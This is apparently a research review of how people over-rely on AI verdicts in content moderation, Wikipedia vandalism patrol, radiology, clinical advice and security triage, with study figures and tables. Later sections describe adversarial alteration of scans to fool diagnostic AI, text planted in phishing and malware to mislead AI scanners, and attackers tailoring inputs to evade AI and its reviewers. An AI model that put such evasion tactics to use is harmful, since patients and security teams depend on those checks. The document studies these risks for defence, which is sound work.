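The experiment may overstate how well people would do in practice, because everyone knew they were looking for deepfakes. In *Diverse Misinformation*, people who had not been warned were right only 51% of the time. The two studies used different participants and videos, so the warning may not explain the whole gap. But a moderator checking posts for threats, nudity and spam may not be thinking about deepfakes either.

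### Newer experiments with faces, text and voices

In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) showed people 80 faces, each with a prediction that the face was real or synthetic. Half of the predictions were wrong, so they contained no information. Participants who believed an AI had made the predictions agreed with 76% of the correct ones and 45% of the wrong ones. Their overall accuracy was 66%, about the same as the 67% of an earlier group who had worked without help.

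The figures do not support Pearson and colleagues' conclusion that participants used the guidance strategically because they followed it more often when it was right. People who ignored the predictions and were right 67% of the time would agree with about 67% of the correct predictions and 33% of the wrong ones. Participants' actual agreement was 9 points higher for correct predictions and 12 points higher for wrong ones, so both kinds influenced them almost equally. People who said they always used the guidance were also about 8 points less accurate than those who said they ignored it. Another group followed the same predictions nearly as often when they were labelled as coming from humans, which suggests that people were responding to advice in general more than to AI.

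People also follow an AI's "truthful" verdicts more closely than its "deceptive" ones. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people to judge written accounts of events such as car accidents and missed deadlines, some of which contained lies. Participants saw an invented AI's rating on a scale from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true) and then gave their own. They lowered the AI's "truthful" ratings by 5 points on average but raised its "deceptive" ratings by 19. The AI's ratings averaged roughly 25 points from the middle, so a typical "truthful" verdict led to a final rating of about +20 and a typical "deceptive" one to about −5, close to undecided.

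When the AI was right 89% of the time, this caution made people much worse than the AI alone at telling lies from true accounts. They scored 0.76 and the AI 0.90 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. To explain the caution, Loconte and colleagues point to people's tendency to assume others are honest and to the social cost of calling someone a liar. They also report that people disagreed more with the AI when it was more confident, but this is partly because a rating of −45 leaves more room for disagreement than one of −5. Moderators may be more willing to accept an accusation, since removing bad posts is their job.

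An AI's "authentic" verdict is almost worthless if the AI misses most fakes. Tan and colleagues tested four AI models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on the kinds of photos people submit in consumer disputes. The models never called an authentic photo fake, but they caught only 5.9% of the fakes from the hardest image generator. Suppose one photo in 20 is a fake from that generator. An "authentic" verdict then raises the chance that a photo is real from 95% to only 95.3%, which gives a reviewer little more reason to trust the photo than before. The 136 people in the study did no better than chance on these fakes.

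Newer models may do better, but results depend heavily on which generator made the image. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that the best models now beat people on portraits from two older generators, but a deceiver can use the latest one. Results also depend on the medium. In *Is this real?*, an algorithm outperformed people on fake images of faces, while people outperformed a different algorithm on fake videos. A moderator who has learned to trust AI verdicts on photos could therefore trust them too much on videos.

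Human review adds the most protection when people and the AI make different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that people's errors were largely unrelated to the models' errors, but on the hardest fakes people were effectively guessing. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) discusses a study in which people and detectors tended to fail on similar kinds of attack. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, when one person had disagreed with a wrong AI answer, a second person who had not seen that answer also disagreed with it only 47% of the time. The AI often made mistakes on cases that people also found difficult.

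For voice, researchers have mostly tested people and detectors separately. *Warning*, a 2023 study of speech deepfakes, found that detectors separated real from fake speech perfectly in conditions they had learned from. In unfamiliar conditions they scored 25% on a measure where guessing scores 50%, while people scored about 74%. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) reports that people catch as many fake voices as they did in 2021, but that their accuracy on real voices has fallen by 8.6 points. It attributes this to growing scepticism, not to a lost ability to detect fakes. In signal detection terms, though, the same hit rate with more false alarms means lower sensitivity. Listeners are keeping up with better fakes only by doubting more real people. It is still unknown whether a detector's verdict would help them, and the study leaves that question to future work.

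Telling people the right answers improves their accuracy only modestly. In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), participants judged deepfake videos, learned which ones they had got wrong, and then judged the same videos again. Their accuracy rose from about 60% to 68% on one set and from 63% to 68% on the other. They also changed 18% to 20% of their initially correct answers to wrong ones. A moderator who gets occasional feedback on different videos will probably learn less.

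### Flags on Wikipedia

Some evidence from real work comes from Wikipedia, where volunteers watch a list of recent edits and undo, or "revert", the bad ones. A machine learning system called ORES scores each edit from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be damaging. Edits that score above a threshold get a coloured flag meaning "maybe damaging", "likely damaging" or "very likely damaging", and volunteers can choose which flags they see.

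TeBlunthuis and colleagues studied these flags in 23 language editions between January 2019 and March 2020, using a regression discontinuity design. The idea is to compare edits that score just below a threshold with edits that score just above it. Because the threshold is arbitrary, the two groups should be almost equally harmful, much as students who barely fail an exam know about as much as those who barely pass. A sudden jump in reverts at the threshold is therefore an effect of the flag. These are the model's estimates for English Wikipedia:

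| Threshold | Editors | Reverted just below | Reverted just above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maybe damaging | All | about 6% | about 17% |
| Likely damaging | All | about 25% | about 47% |
| Very likely damaging | All | about 73% | about 80% |
| Maybe damaging | Unregistered | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| Maybe damaging | Registered | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| Likely damaging | Unregistered | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| Likely damaging | Registered | 15.5% | 44.5% |

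The volunteers might have reverted harmless edits because of the flags, or missed damaging ones that had no flag. The second seems to explain much of the jump. TeBlunthuis and colleagues checked how often a third person restored a reverted edit, a sign that the revert was unfair. For unregistered editors this happened in only about 3% of cases, and slightly less often when the edit had a "likely damaging" flag. If the reverts just above the "maybe damaging" threshold were mostly deserved, volunteers made omission errors on a large scale, catching only about a third of the equally bad edits just below it.

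However, the third person may have seen the same flag and trusted it, so a low rate of restored edits does not prove that the reverts were right. TeBlunthuis and colleagues also warn that bots revert some edits at the highest threshold, which makes that result less reliable.

The flags had the greatest effect on registered editors, who normally escape scrutiny. Without a "likely damaging" flag, volunteers reverted unregistered editors twice as often as registered ones with similar scores, but with it they treated the two groups almost alike. TeBlunthuis and colleagues see this as a gain in fairness. However, registering an account still protects a vandal whose edits score below the flagging threshold, though it loses much of that effect once an edit is flagged.

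A profile page seems to protect an editor from being reverted, even after a flag. At the "maybe damaging" threshold, the revert rate rose from 5.6% to 18.1% for registered editors without a profile page, but only from 4% to 7.4% for those with one. Anyone can create such a page in a minute. The researchers could not assign pages at random, though, so editors who have one may differ in other ways.

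The designers of ORES think that few editors shape their edits to evade it, so this is mainly evidence about ordinary vandalism. But ORES scores are public, and a determined vandal could use them to learn which edits stay below the threshold. Volunteers would then be least likely to review the edits designed to deceive them.

### How much is known about employed moderators?

Few studies observe moderators at work, and fewer still involve employees of large platforms. In *Venire* (Koshy, 2024), volunteer community moderators talked through their reasoning while using a machine learning tool on real cases. The tool predicts which cases moderators are likely to disagree about, so that several can review them together. It made their decisions more consistent and helped them resolve difficult cases more confidently. But a fake that fools every moderator causes no disagreement, so such a tool could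 easily fail to flag it.

Dang and colleagues wanted to help commercial moderators, who may suffer lasting psychological harm from the images they see. They recruited online crowdworkers to test whether people can still classify disturbing images when software blurs them. Blurring could also hide the small flaws that reveal a fake, a risk that matters more now than it did in 2018.

How much employees over-rely on AI verdicts is uncertain because studies of them are lacking. They know the rules better than crowdworkers do and see far more examples, which should help them catch mistakes. But they work for months under time targets, and disagreeing with the AI may take them longer or lower their accuracy score. A half-hour experiment with volunteers doesn't reproduce this experience or pressure. A platform could measure over-reliance among its own moderators with a trial like Bono's.

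### True facts with a misleading conclusion

Fact-checkers also face subtler deception, in which every number is correct but the conclusion is false. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, Thinh, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 22 people from universities to check an article about films against the data behind it. The researchers had written six claims into the article. Three were true, two were misleading and one could not be settled with the data. Participants could ask GPT-4.1 for an automatic verdict, question it in a chat, search the data or draw their own charts.

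| Type of claim | AI tool matched the researchers | Participants matched the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| True | 44 of 45 | 42 of 45 |
| Misleading | 12 of 29 | 15 of 29 |
| Unverifiable | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Both the tool and the participants were nearly perfect on true claims and poor on misleading ones. Most of the mistakes came from one claim, that dramas have the highest average rating on the film site IMDb and therefore audiences universally prefer serious storytelling. The statistic is correct, but the conclusion does not follow from it.

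The study does not show that the AI caused people's mistakes, because there was no group without AI and some participants examined the data themselves before asking for a verdict. The 29 verdicts cover only two misleading claims, so the difference between 12 and 15 means little. Participants must have correctly overruled the tool in at least three cases. One stopped using automatic verdicts after seeing the tool make a mistake.

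Even so, this pattern of errors would help a deceiver. Suppose one claim in 20 is misleading and the tool performs as it did here, approving the misleading claims it misjudges. It would approve nearly 60% of the misleading claims, yet about 97% of its "verified" verdicts would be correct. A fact-checker would rarely see it fail and would have good reason to trust it. A deceiver could exploit this by surrounding one false conclusion with accurate statistics, and a persuasive explanation from the AI might make the conclusion more convincing.

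Reviewers who check the data by hand can still miss a false claim. Participants often drew a chart to check the AI's verdict, and ten of the 22 treated a chart they had made themselves as enough evidence to stop checking. A chart of average ratings by genre would confirm the true part of the claim, that dramas have the highest average rating, but checking the false part, about what audiences prefer, would require asking a different question.

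## How do clinicians respond to wrong AI advice and to manipulated scans?

Clinicians often follow wrong AI advice, but how often depends heavily on the task. In three experiments that measured this, the share of wrong advice they accepted ranged from about one in seven to one in two. Nearly all of this evidence comes from scans and case descriptions that nobody had altered to deceive. Other studies tested whether doctors notice altered or artificial images, and many doctors did not, even after a warning. Those studies mostly did not include an AI verdict, so the combined effect of a manipulated scan and a wrong verdict has to be inferred from the two sets of studies.

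### Reading mammograms with a wrong suggestion

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Beside each image, the researchers showed a grade that they presented as an AI's but had chosen themselves. The first ten suggested grades were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

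| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers acknowledged that they never measured how the radiologists performed without AI, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, so the 80% in the first column is not a baseline. Correct suggestions probably raised that figure, just as wrong ones lowered the 20% in the second column. Radiologists also disagree about exact grades when they work alone, and some neighbouring grades lead to the same treatment, so not every error in the table would have harmed a patient.

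Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that a system in clinical use would make far fewer errors than 12 in 40. This makes it hard to estimate the size of the effect in a hospital, and it isn't obvious whether it would be larger or smaller. Radiologists who see a wrong suggestion every few minutes have more chances to become suspicious than those who see one a month.

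*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) gives a cleaner measure, because it used a commercial AI and tested the same people without it. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, interpreted 60 mammograms, then six weeks later interpreted the same 60 with the AI's marks on them. The researchers had picked the cases so that the AI was wrong on 28, missing 14 cancers and raising false alarms on 14 healthy women.

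On the cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it, so their miss rate rose by 32 points, from 29% to 61%. The rise among Bono's phishing analysts was similar, at 29 points, although the two groups had little in common except that the AI had found nothing in both cases.

False alarms would normally be expected to increase recalls, but here they were followed by a decrease. The readers would have recalled 79% of these healthy women for further tests without the AI, and only 61% with its marks in front of them. One explanation is that the AI marked any region scoring at least 10 out of 100, so many of its false alarms had low scores. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a trade report on the published study, shows a healthy woman's mammogram with three marks that scored 35, 35 and 10.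 Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it when working alone, but only two did so with the AI. A reader may well take a score of 35 as reassurance.

The order of the rounds could also explain the result. Every reader did the unaided round first, so anything that made them less willing to recall women in the second round would have lowered both figures. A study that varied the order could rule this out. The 32 points are also a rough estimate because they come from ten readers and 14 missed cancers.

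The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes. On the cancers the AI had missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. That difference seems too small to explain why readers missed more of these cancers with the AI, which suggests that they looked at some of them and dismissed them. Where readers look may still matter. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* describes another eye-tracking study, in which radiologists with AI support spent more time on the areas the AI flagged and less on the rest of the breast. Their accuracy improved overall, but a cancer the AI missed would be in the area they spent less time on.

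Taib and colleagues conclude that developers should set the AI's threshold to avoid missed cancers, since readers can dismiss a false alarm. They also want no increase in the number of marks, because reading took 34 seconds with four or more marks and 25 with none. For any given AI, these goals conflict, because a lower threshold catches more cancers by marking more regions. Too many alarms can also reduce attention, as already seen in security analysts.

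Experience seems to protect readers better against false alarms than against misses. In the Dratsch experiment, inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to accept a grade that was too high. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI flagged a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, down from 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. Experts can examine and reject the spot the AI flags in a false alarm, but they have no such spot to check when it misses something. The NHS readers' 14 years of experience did not prevent the loss in that case.

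### Wrong diagnoses and dangerous doses

A language model gives its advice in sentences, often with reasons, and the doctor can't check it by looking at one spot on an image. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

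Physicians who received unaltered AI advice named the correct diagnosis as their first choice in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those whose advice included planted errors. The second figure includes three cases where the advice was still correct. If the physicians did as well on those cases as the other group did, they were right about 62% of the time when the advice was wrong.

The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may come from help that one group received and the other did not. It also had no untrained group, as Sánchez points out, so it shows that the course failed to prevent the problem but not whether the course reduced it.

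Doctors can also fail to benefit from good AI advice. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through complex cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Nobody measured why the physicians gained so little. They may have asked poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

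*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports the most reassuring experiment. In a mock intensive-care ward with a mannequin, a working monitor and a researcher playing the nurse, 38 intensive-care physicians prescribed fluids and a drug that raises blood pressure for six simulated patients with sepsis. The physicians chose their own doses before seeing an AI's recommendations, which were safe for four patients and dangerous for two. They then said whether they would stop a machine from giving the recommended doses.

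Physicians stopped 83% of the dangerous recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The first figure rises to 92% if it includes physicians who asked for a senior colleague's opinion, which would probably also have stopped the recommendation. Junior physicians asked for that help 70% of the time, compared with 28% for senior physicians. In some trials the "nurse" then tried three times to change the physician's mind, and succeeded only 5% of the time.

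Several features of the study made the unsafe doses easy to catch. The doses were extreme by design, which Festor and colleagues say may have inflated the stopping rate. The physicians had as much time as they wanted, and they knew that nobody had yet tested the AI on current patients.

A second measure from the same experiment is less comforting. Festor and colleagues calculated how far each physician moved from the first dose towards the AI's:

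influence = (final dose − first dose) / (AI's dose − first dose)

An influence of 0 means that the physician ignored the advice, and 1 means that she adopted it. The researchers found no significant difference in influence between safe and unsafe recommendations, though this does not prove that the influence was equal. Suppose a physician plans to give 100 ml of fluid an hour and moves a tenth of the way towards the AI's recommendation. She gives 110 ml if the AI recommends 200 ml, and 190 ml if it recommends a dangerous 1,000 ml. She could refuse the AI's dose and still let it shift her own, which researchers would miss if they asked only whether physicians would stop the AI.

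### Dermatologists who kept their own answers

Some specialists hardly respond to AI advice. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, showed 223 dermatologists 24 sets of skin lesion images. The dermatologists classified each lesion as benign or malignant, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer.

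Dermatologists seldom changed their answers when the AI disagreed. They switched in 139 (10%) of the 1,384 cases where they were wrong and the AI was right, and kept their answer in 487 (86%) of the 569 cases where they were right and the AI was wrong. Their accuracy rose by one percentage point.

After seeing the AI's advice, the dermatologists corrected 139 mistakes and made 82 new ones, a net gain of 57 correct answers in 5,352 judgments. If they had adopted the AI's answer at every disagreement, the net gain would have been 815, or about 15 percentage points. They switched to the AI's answer in 14% of the disagreements where it was wrong and 10% of those where it was right, so their 86% rate of resisting bad advice is no sign that they could tell it from good advice. The two rates come from different cases, so the 4-point gap itself may mean little.

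Dermatologists with more experience relied on the AI less. This would help them avoid its errors, but they would also benefit less from its correct verdicts.

### Nurses who accepted half the wrong advice

Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations*, found the opposite pattern in a pilot study of 59 nurses and nine physicians. Each participant read 21 short cases of the kind seen in primary care, each with a diagnosis and recommendation from a language model. Eleven of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each one, rated their trust in it and then learned whether it was correct.

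The participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations, exactly half. Yet they reported less trust in wrong recommendations than in right ones, by 0.77 points on a seven-point scale after adjustment for other factors. A hospital that surveyed only their trust would have found that they trusted wrong advice less, but would have missed how often they accepted it.

Feedback did not visibly help. The first four recommendations were correct and the fifth was wrong, and 28 of the 68 participants (41%) accepted it. Participants then knew that the AI made mistakes, but they accepted the ten later wrong recommendations 51% of the time. The cases differed in difficulty, so some participants may still have learned from the feedback. But the AI was right only 48% of the time, so they had good reason to reject more of its recommendations.

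The participants came from a paid online panel that did not verify their credentials, and the nurses judged diagnoses that doctors would usually make. Participants rejected or left unanswered 16% of the correct recommendations.

### Expertise, task and ease of checking

Three of these experiments report how clinicians treated both right and wrong advice.

| Clinicians | Task | Gave their own answer first | Accepted wrong advice | Accepted right advice |
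|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care physicians | Drug and fluid doses | Yes | 17% | 71% |
| Dermatologists, where they disagreed with the AI | Skin lesions | Yes | 14% | 10% |
| Mostly nurses | Primary-care diagnoses | No | 50% | 84% |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the dermatologists' row excludes cases where they already agreed with the AI, and "accepted" in the first row means only that the physician would not have stopped the dose. The differences are still large enough to need explaining.

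Expertise explains some of these differences. The intensive-care physicians and dermatologists were doing work they normally do, while most of the nurses were not. Someone who can't reach an answer on her own has little basis for questioning the AI's. This fits the Dratsch results, in which the most experienced radiologists resisted wrong grades about twice as well as the least experienced. But expertise can't explain why veteran NHS readers missed so many cancers.

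Ease of checking may explain that. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when a clinician can easily verify its output, for example by inspecting the region it has marked, and least when checking a diagnosis requires the same reasoning as making one. He presents this as a hypothesis that no trial has tested. It accounts for the intensive-care result, because a physician can see at a glance that a dose is ten times too high. It also suggests why it is so hard for readers to catch a cancer that the AI has missed. Without a mark to inspect, the reader has to search the whole image herself, which is the work the AI is meant to save her.

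The studies also differed in when clinicians saw the advice. The intensive-care physicians and dermatologists made their own judgments first, and both groups mostly kept to them after seeing the advice. Because the studies differed in many other ways, they can't show how much of this was due to the order.

The source of the advice seems to matter less. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert. Pearson and colleagues found similar results with synthetic faces.

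In the intensive-care experiment, the wrong answer was extreme and the physician had time to think. Someone trying to deceive a clinician would have a better chance with a slightly wrong answer on a difficult case, shown to a clinician in a hurry. Emergency triage often involves these conditions, but research on it has concentrated on other questions. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies, of which 20 concerned screening or triage. These emphasised how fast patients moved through the system, whether urgent cases came first, and how many cases the AI helped to find. Such measures can show that AI speeds up care, but not what a triage nurse does when it ranks a heart attack as minor. Across the whole review, 57 studies measured trust, and 41 of those relied mainly on clinicians' self-reports.

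Clinicians may also be unable to find out how often their system fails. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a commercial model for predicting sepsis before anyone evaluated it independently. Sánchez recounts that when researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that 88% of its alerts were false. Like the security analysts, the doctors could notice false alerts but were unlikely to notice the cases the system missed.

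Using AI may also weaken the skills clinicians need when it fails, as Bainbridge predicted for process operators. Sánchez reports a Polish study of 19 experienced endoscopists that covered only colonoscopies performed without AI. The endoscopists found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before their centres introduced an AI aid, and in 22.4% in the three months after. Other changes over those months could have caused the drop, so the study suggests but does not establish that using AI weakened their skills.

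### The Swedish screening trial

Despite all this, AI can improve results in practice. The best evidence is MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported breast screening or to the usual procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results:

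| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

An interval cancer is a cancer diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was not appreciably worse, and it did.

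The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it needs careful interpretation because the trial counted a cancer as missed only if it was diagnosed before the next screening (an "interval cancer"). AI-supported reading found about 75 more cancers than the usual procedure but left only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers probably would not have surfaced by then. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm. The trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis.

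Wrong AI verdicts do a lot of damage in the laboratory, but AI can still help in breast screening, largely because of the workflow. In the one described in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), the AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of mammograms at each level. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. A radiologist therefore looked at every mammogram, unlike the analysts under Bono's "resolve-benign" policy, who never see the emails that the agent has cleared. The AI's marks were available only for scores of 8 and above, and the radiologist read the images once before switching on the marks. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone.

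The procedure concentrated radiologists' time on the women most likely to have cancer. It cut readings by 44%, from 83,231 to 46,345 in the first 80,000 women, but kept two readers for the tenth at highest risk. Radiologists were also told to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the alarm was obviously false, so ignoring the AI required a deliberate decision.

AI errors are also far rarer in real screening than in a test set. The NHS readers saw 60 cases, including 14 cancers that the AI had missed. In the Swedish trial, screening found about six cancers per 1,000 women, and in earlier studies the same AI had placed 87% to 90% of screen-detected cancers in the top risk group. If the AI's low scores lead readers to miss a few cancers but its high scores help them find many more, screening still finds more cancers overall.

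The trial compared two whole procedures and did not isolate what radiologists did when the AI was wrong, so it does not contradict the experiments. Radiologists could see the risk score before they read the images, and a score of 2 may have led some of them to clear a scan with a visible cancer. In earlier studies, only 45% of interval cancers fell in the top risk group, so the rest would have had a lower score and a single reader.

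The arrangement also depends on the AI's mistakes being accidental. Anyone who could lower the AI's score for a particular mammogram would prevent a second reader from checking it and give the first reader a reason to examine it less carefully.

### Scans altered to hide or add disease

Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety under attacks of adversarial images*, altered mammograms to make a cancer-detecting AI misjudge them. The AI misdiagnosed 69.1% of the altered images whose originals it had classified correctly. Five breast radiologists then tried to identify the altered images by eye, and their detection rates ranged from 29% to 71%. Some of that variation may reflect different thresholds for calling an image fake rather than different skill.

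In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky and colleagues (2019) added lung tumours to some CT scans and removed them from others. Three radiologists who did not know about the tampering diagnosed cancer in nearly all the scans with an added tumour and declared more than nine in ten of those with a removed tumour healthy. The researchers then told them about the tampering and gave them another 20 scans. The radiologists still accepted at least 60% of the added tumours as real and missed close to nine in ten of the removed ones. An AI for lung cancer screening also failed on the altered scans.

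The warning helped more with added tumours than with removed ones, probably because radiologists can examine an added tumour for flaws. After a removal, they have to notice that a patch of normal-looking lung has been altered.

How much a human reviewer can help depends on whether the alteration misleads only the AI or the reviewer too. If the disease is still visible to a person, a radiologist can catch it, and the NHS study gives the nearest available estimate of how often she would miss it after seeing the AI's "clear" result. That estimate may be too high, because the cancers in the study were hard to detect and the AI had missed them without any tampering, whereas an attacker might hide an obvious tumour from the AI. Other alterations, like those in the CT study, mislead both the AI and the radiologist. Their agreement then looks like confirmation, and a second radiologist reading the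 same images would probably agree too.

### Entirely artificial images

A general chatbot can now create a convincing scan from scratch, which once took specialist skill. *Deepfake X-rays challenge radiologists and AI detection, study finds* (Iversen, 2026) reports on an experiment in which Mickael Tordjman and colleagues showed 264 X-rays to 17 radiologists from 12 centres in six countries. Half the X-rays were synthetic, made with ChatGPT or RoentGen, a model that generates chest X-rays.

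Particle.news' *Deepfake X-Rays Can Fool Radiologists and AI, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that only seven of 17 radiologists (41%) suspected that any of the images were artificial when they did not know the study's purpose. Once they knew it, they classified about 75% of images correctly. Individual scores ranged from 58% to 92% and did not depend on years of experience.

*Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot*, a report in the urgent-care journal JUCM, adds that the radiologists' diagnoses were about 92% accurate on both real and fake images. Skill at finding disease offers no protection against these fakes, because radiologists can read the fake fractures and diseased lungs as competently as those of real patients.

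Four AI models, all since superseded, were also tested on recognising the ChatGPT images. GPT-4o identified 85% correctly and GPT-5 83%, while Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored below 60%.

In smaller studies of other kinds of image, clinicians' ability to recognise a fake also depended on how it was made. In *Evaluation of Perceptual Realism and Clinical Plausibility of AI-Generated Colon Polyp Images*, 32 gastroenterologists recognised every fake from an older type of generator but only 22.7% of those from a newer type, and senior doctors did no better than trainees. In *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction*, two experienced neuroradiologists labelled 19.3% of synthetic brain scans and 16.7% of real ones as synthetic, so they were guessing, and they usually chose "real".

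That habit makes sense in a hospital, where almost every scan is real. If one X-ray in 1,000 were fake and a radiologist correctly classified 75% of the fakes and 75% of the real images, she would wrongly question about 333 real X-rays for each fake she caught. No hospital could work that way, so telling radiologists to be more suspicious is unlikely to help much.

Records of where an image came from are more promising. One proposal, described in the release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), is for scanners to attach a cryptographic signature linked to the technologist when capturing an image. A later change to the image would break the signature. This would work best for scans made and read within one hospital system. It would be less useful for an image that a patient uploads from home or an insurer receives from an unfamiliar clinic, at least until every scanner signs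 its images.

### Who would do this?

Fraud is the most obvious motive for faking a medical image. Someone suing over an accident could submit an X-ray of a fracture that never happened, a danger Tordjman has raised. A patient could invent an illness to claim insurance, or a clinic could invent one to bill for treatment. In these cases the deceiver supplies the image, so they don't need access to a hospital's computers.

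Harming a patient is harder, because the attacker has to alter a genuine scan before the radiologist sees it. Mirsky and colleagues showed that this is possible when they intercepted scans in a working hospital, with its permission. They suggested that an attacker might want to remove a political candidate from a race, sabotage research or kill someone.

No one knows how often scans are altered or faked outside experiments. The researchers made all the altered and synthetic images in these studies, and Tordjman's remark that "we are potentially only seeing the tip of the iceberg" is a guess about the future. The lack of known victims is only mildly reassuring, because doctors who discover that a treated tumour was never there, or that a patient declared healthy had cancer, would ordinarily suspect a misreading or a mix-up of files. Someone would have to compare the scan with an untouched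 original to discover tampering, and hospitals have little reason to do that after an apparent mistake.

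## How do adversaries take advantage of a reviewer who trusts the AI?

An attacker who fools the AI also gets past many reviewers who would have caught the attack on their own. This makes the AI worth attacking even when a person has the final say. Since 2025, security companies have found malware and phishing emails containing text written for AI scanners. Some of these attempts failed, and in tests some made the AI more suspicious. Attackers can also try to leave the reviewer without a verdict, flood her with false alarms, or exploit the trust she has built up over months.

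### Why average accuracy misleads

Whether an AI helps a reviewer catch a particular class of attack depends on four numbers:

- r is the AI's recall on that class, the share of these attacks that it flags.
- a is the chance that the reviewer accepts a wrong "harmless" verdict.
- b is the chance that the reviewer overrules a correct "malicious" verdict.
- h is the chance that the reviewer misses the attack when she works without AI.

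An attack gets through if the AI misses it and the reviewer agrees, or if the AI flags it and the reviewer dismisses the flag. The share of attacks missed is therefore

(1 − r)a + rb

The AI reduces misses only if this is smaller than h. When a is larger than b, that condition becomes

r > (a − h) / (a − b)

In Bono's phishing trial, analysts who saw the AI's verdicts accepted 46% of its wrong "harmless" verdicts and overruled 12% of its correct "malicious" ones. Analysts without AI missed about 18% of attacks. These rough values give a break-even recall of (0.46 − 0.18) / (0.46 − 0.12), or about 0.82. If the AI catches less than 82% of some class of attack, analysts would miss fewer of those attacks without it.

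The next table applies these rates to two invented recall figures, 95% for ordinary attacks and 30% for tailored ones. The last column assumes the AI closes every item it judges harmless, so a = 1.

| Attacks | AI's recall | Missed without AI | Missed when the reviewer sees every verdict | Missed when nobody reviews cleared items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 18% | 14% | 16% |
| Tailored | 30% | 18% | 36% | 74% |
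| Nine ordinary for each tailored | 88.5% | 18% | 16% | 22% |

A manager would normally see only the bottom row. With a reviewer on every item, the AI's average recall is above break-even and total misses fall from 18% to 16%, but analysts miss twice as many tailored attacks as they would without the AI. Attackers also control what share of attacks are tailored. At these rates, the AI increases total misses once that share passes about a fifth, and a team relying on last quarter's average would be late to notice the change.

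This calculation is only illustrative, because it depends heavily on the difference between 12% and 18% in Bono's trial, which was not statistically significant. If correct alarms did not help analysts, b would equal h and the break-even recall would be 100%, so no AI could reduce misses, though it might still save time. The formula also treats a and h as fixed, but an attack disguised well enough to fool the AI may be harder for people to detect too.

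Averages can also hide large differences in how well an AI dismisses false alarms for different types of attack. *SIR-Bench* (2026) tested an AI agent that investigates security alerts. The agent detected 97.1% of real attacks, compared with 85% to 90% for typical analysts under time pressure, and correctly dismissed 73.4% of false alarms. For brute-force attacks, which involve trying many passwords, it detected 99.3% but dismissed only 61.0% of false alarms. An analyst who knew only the overall figures could easily trust its brute-force alarms too much.

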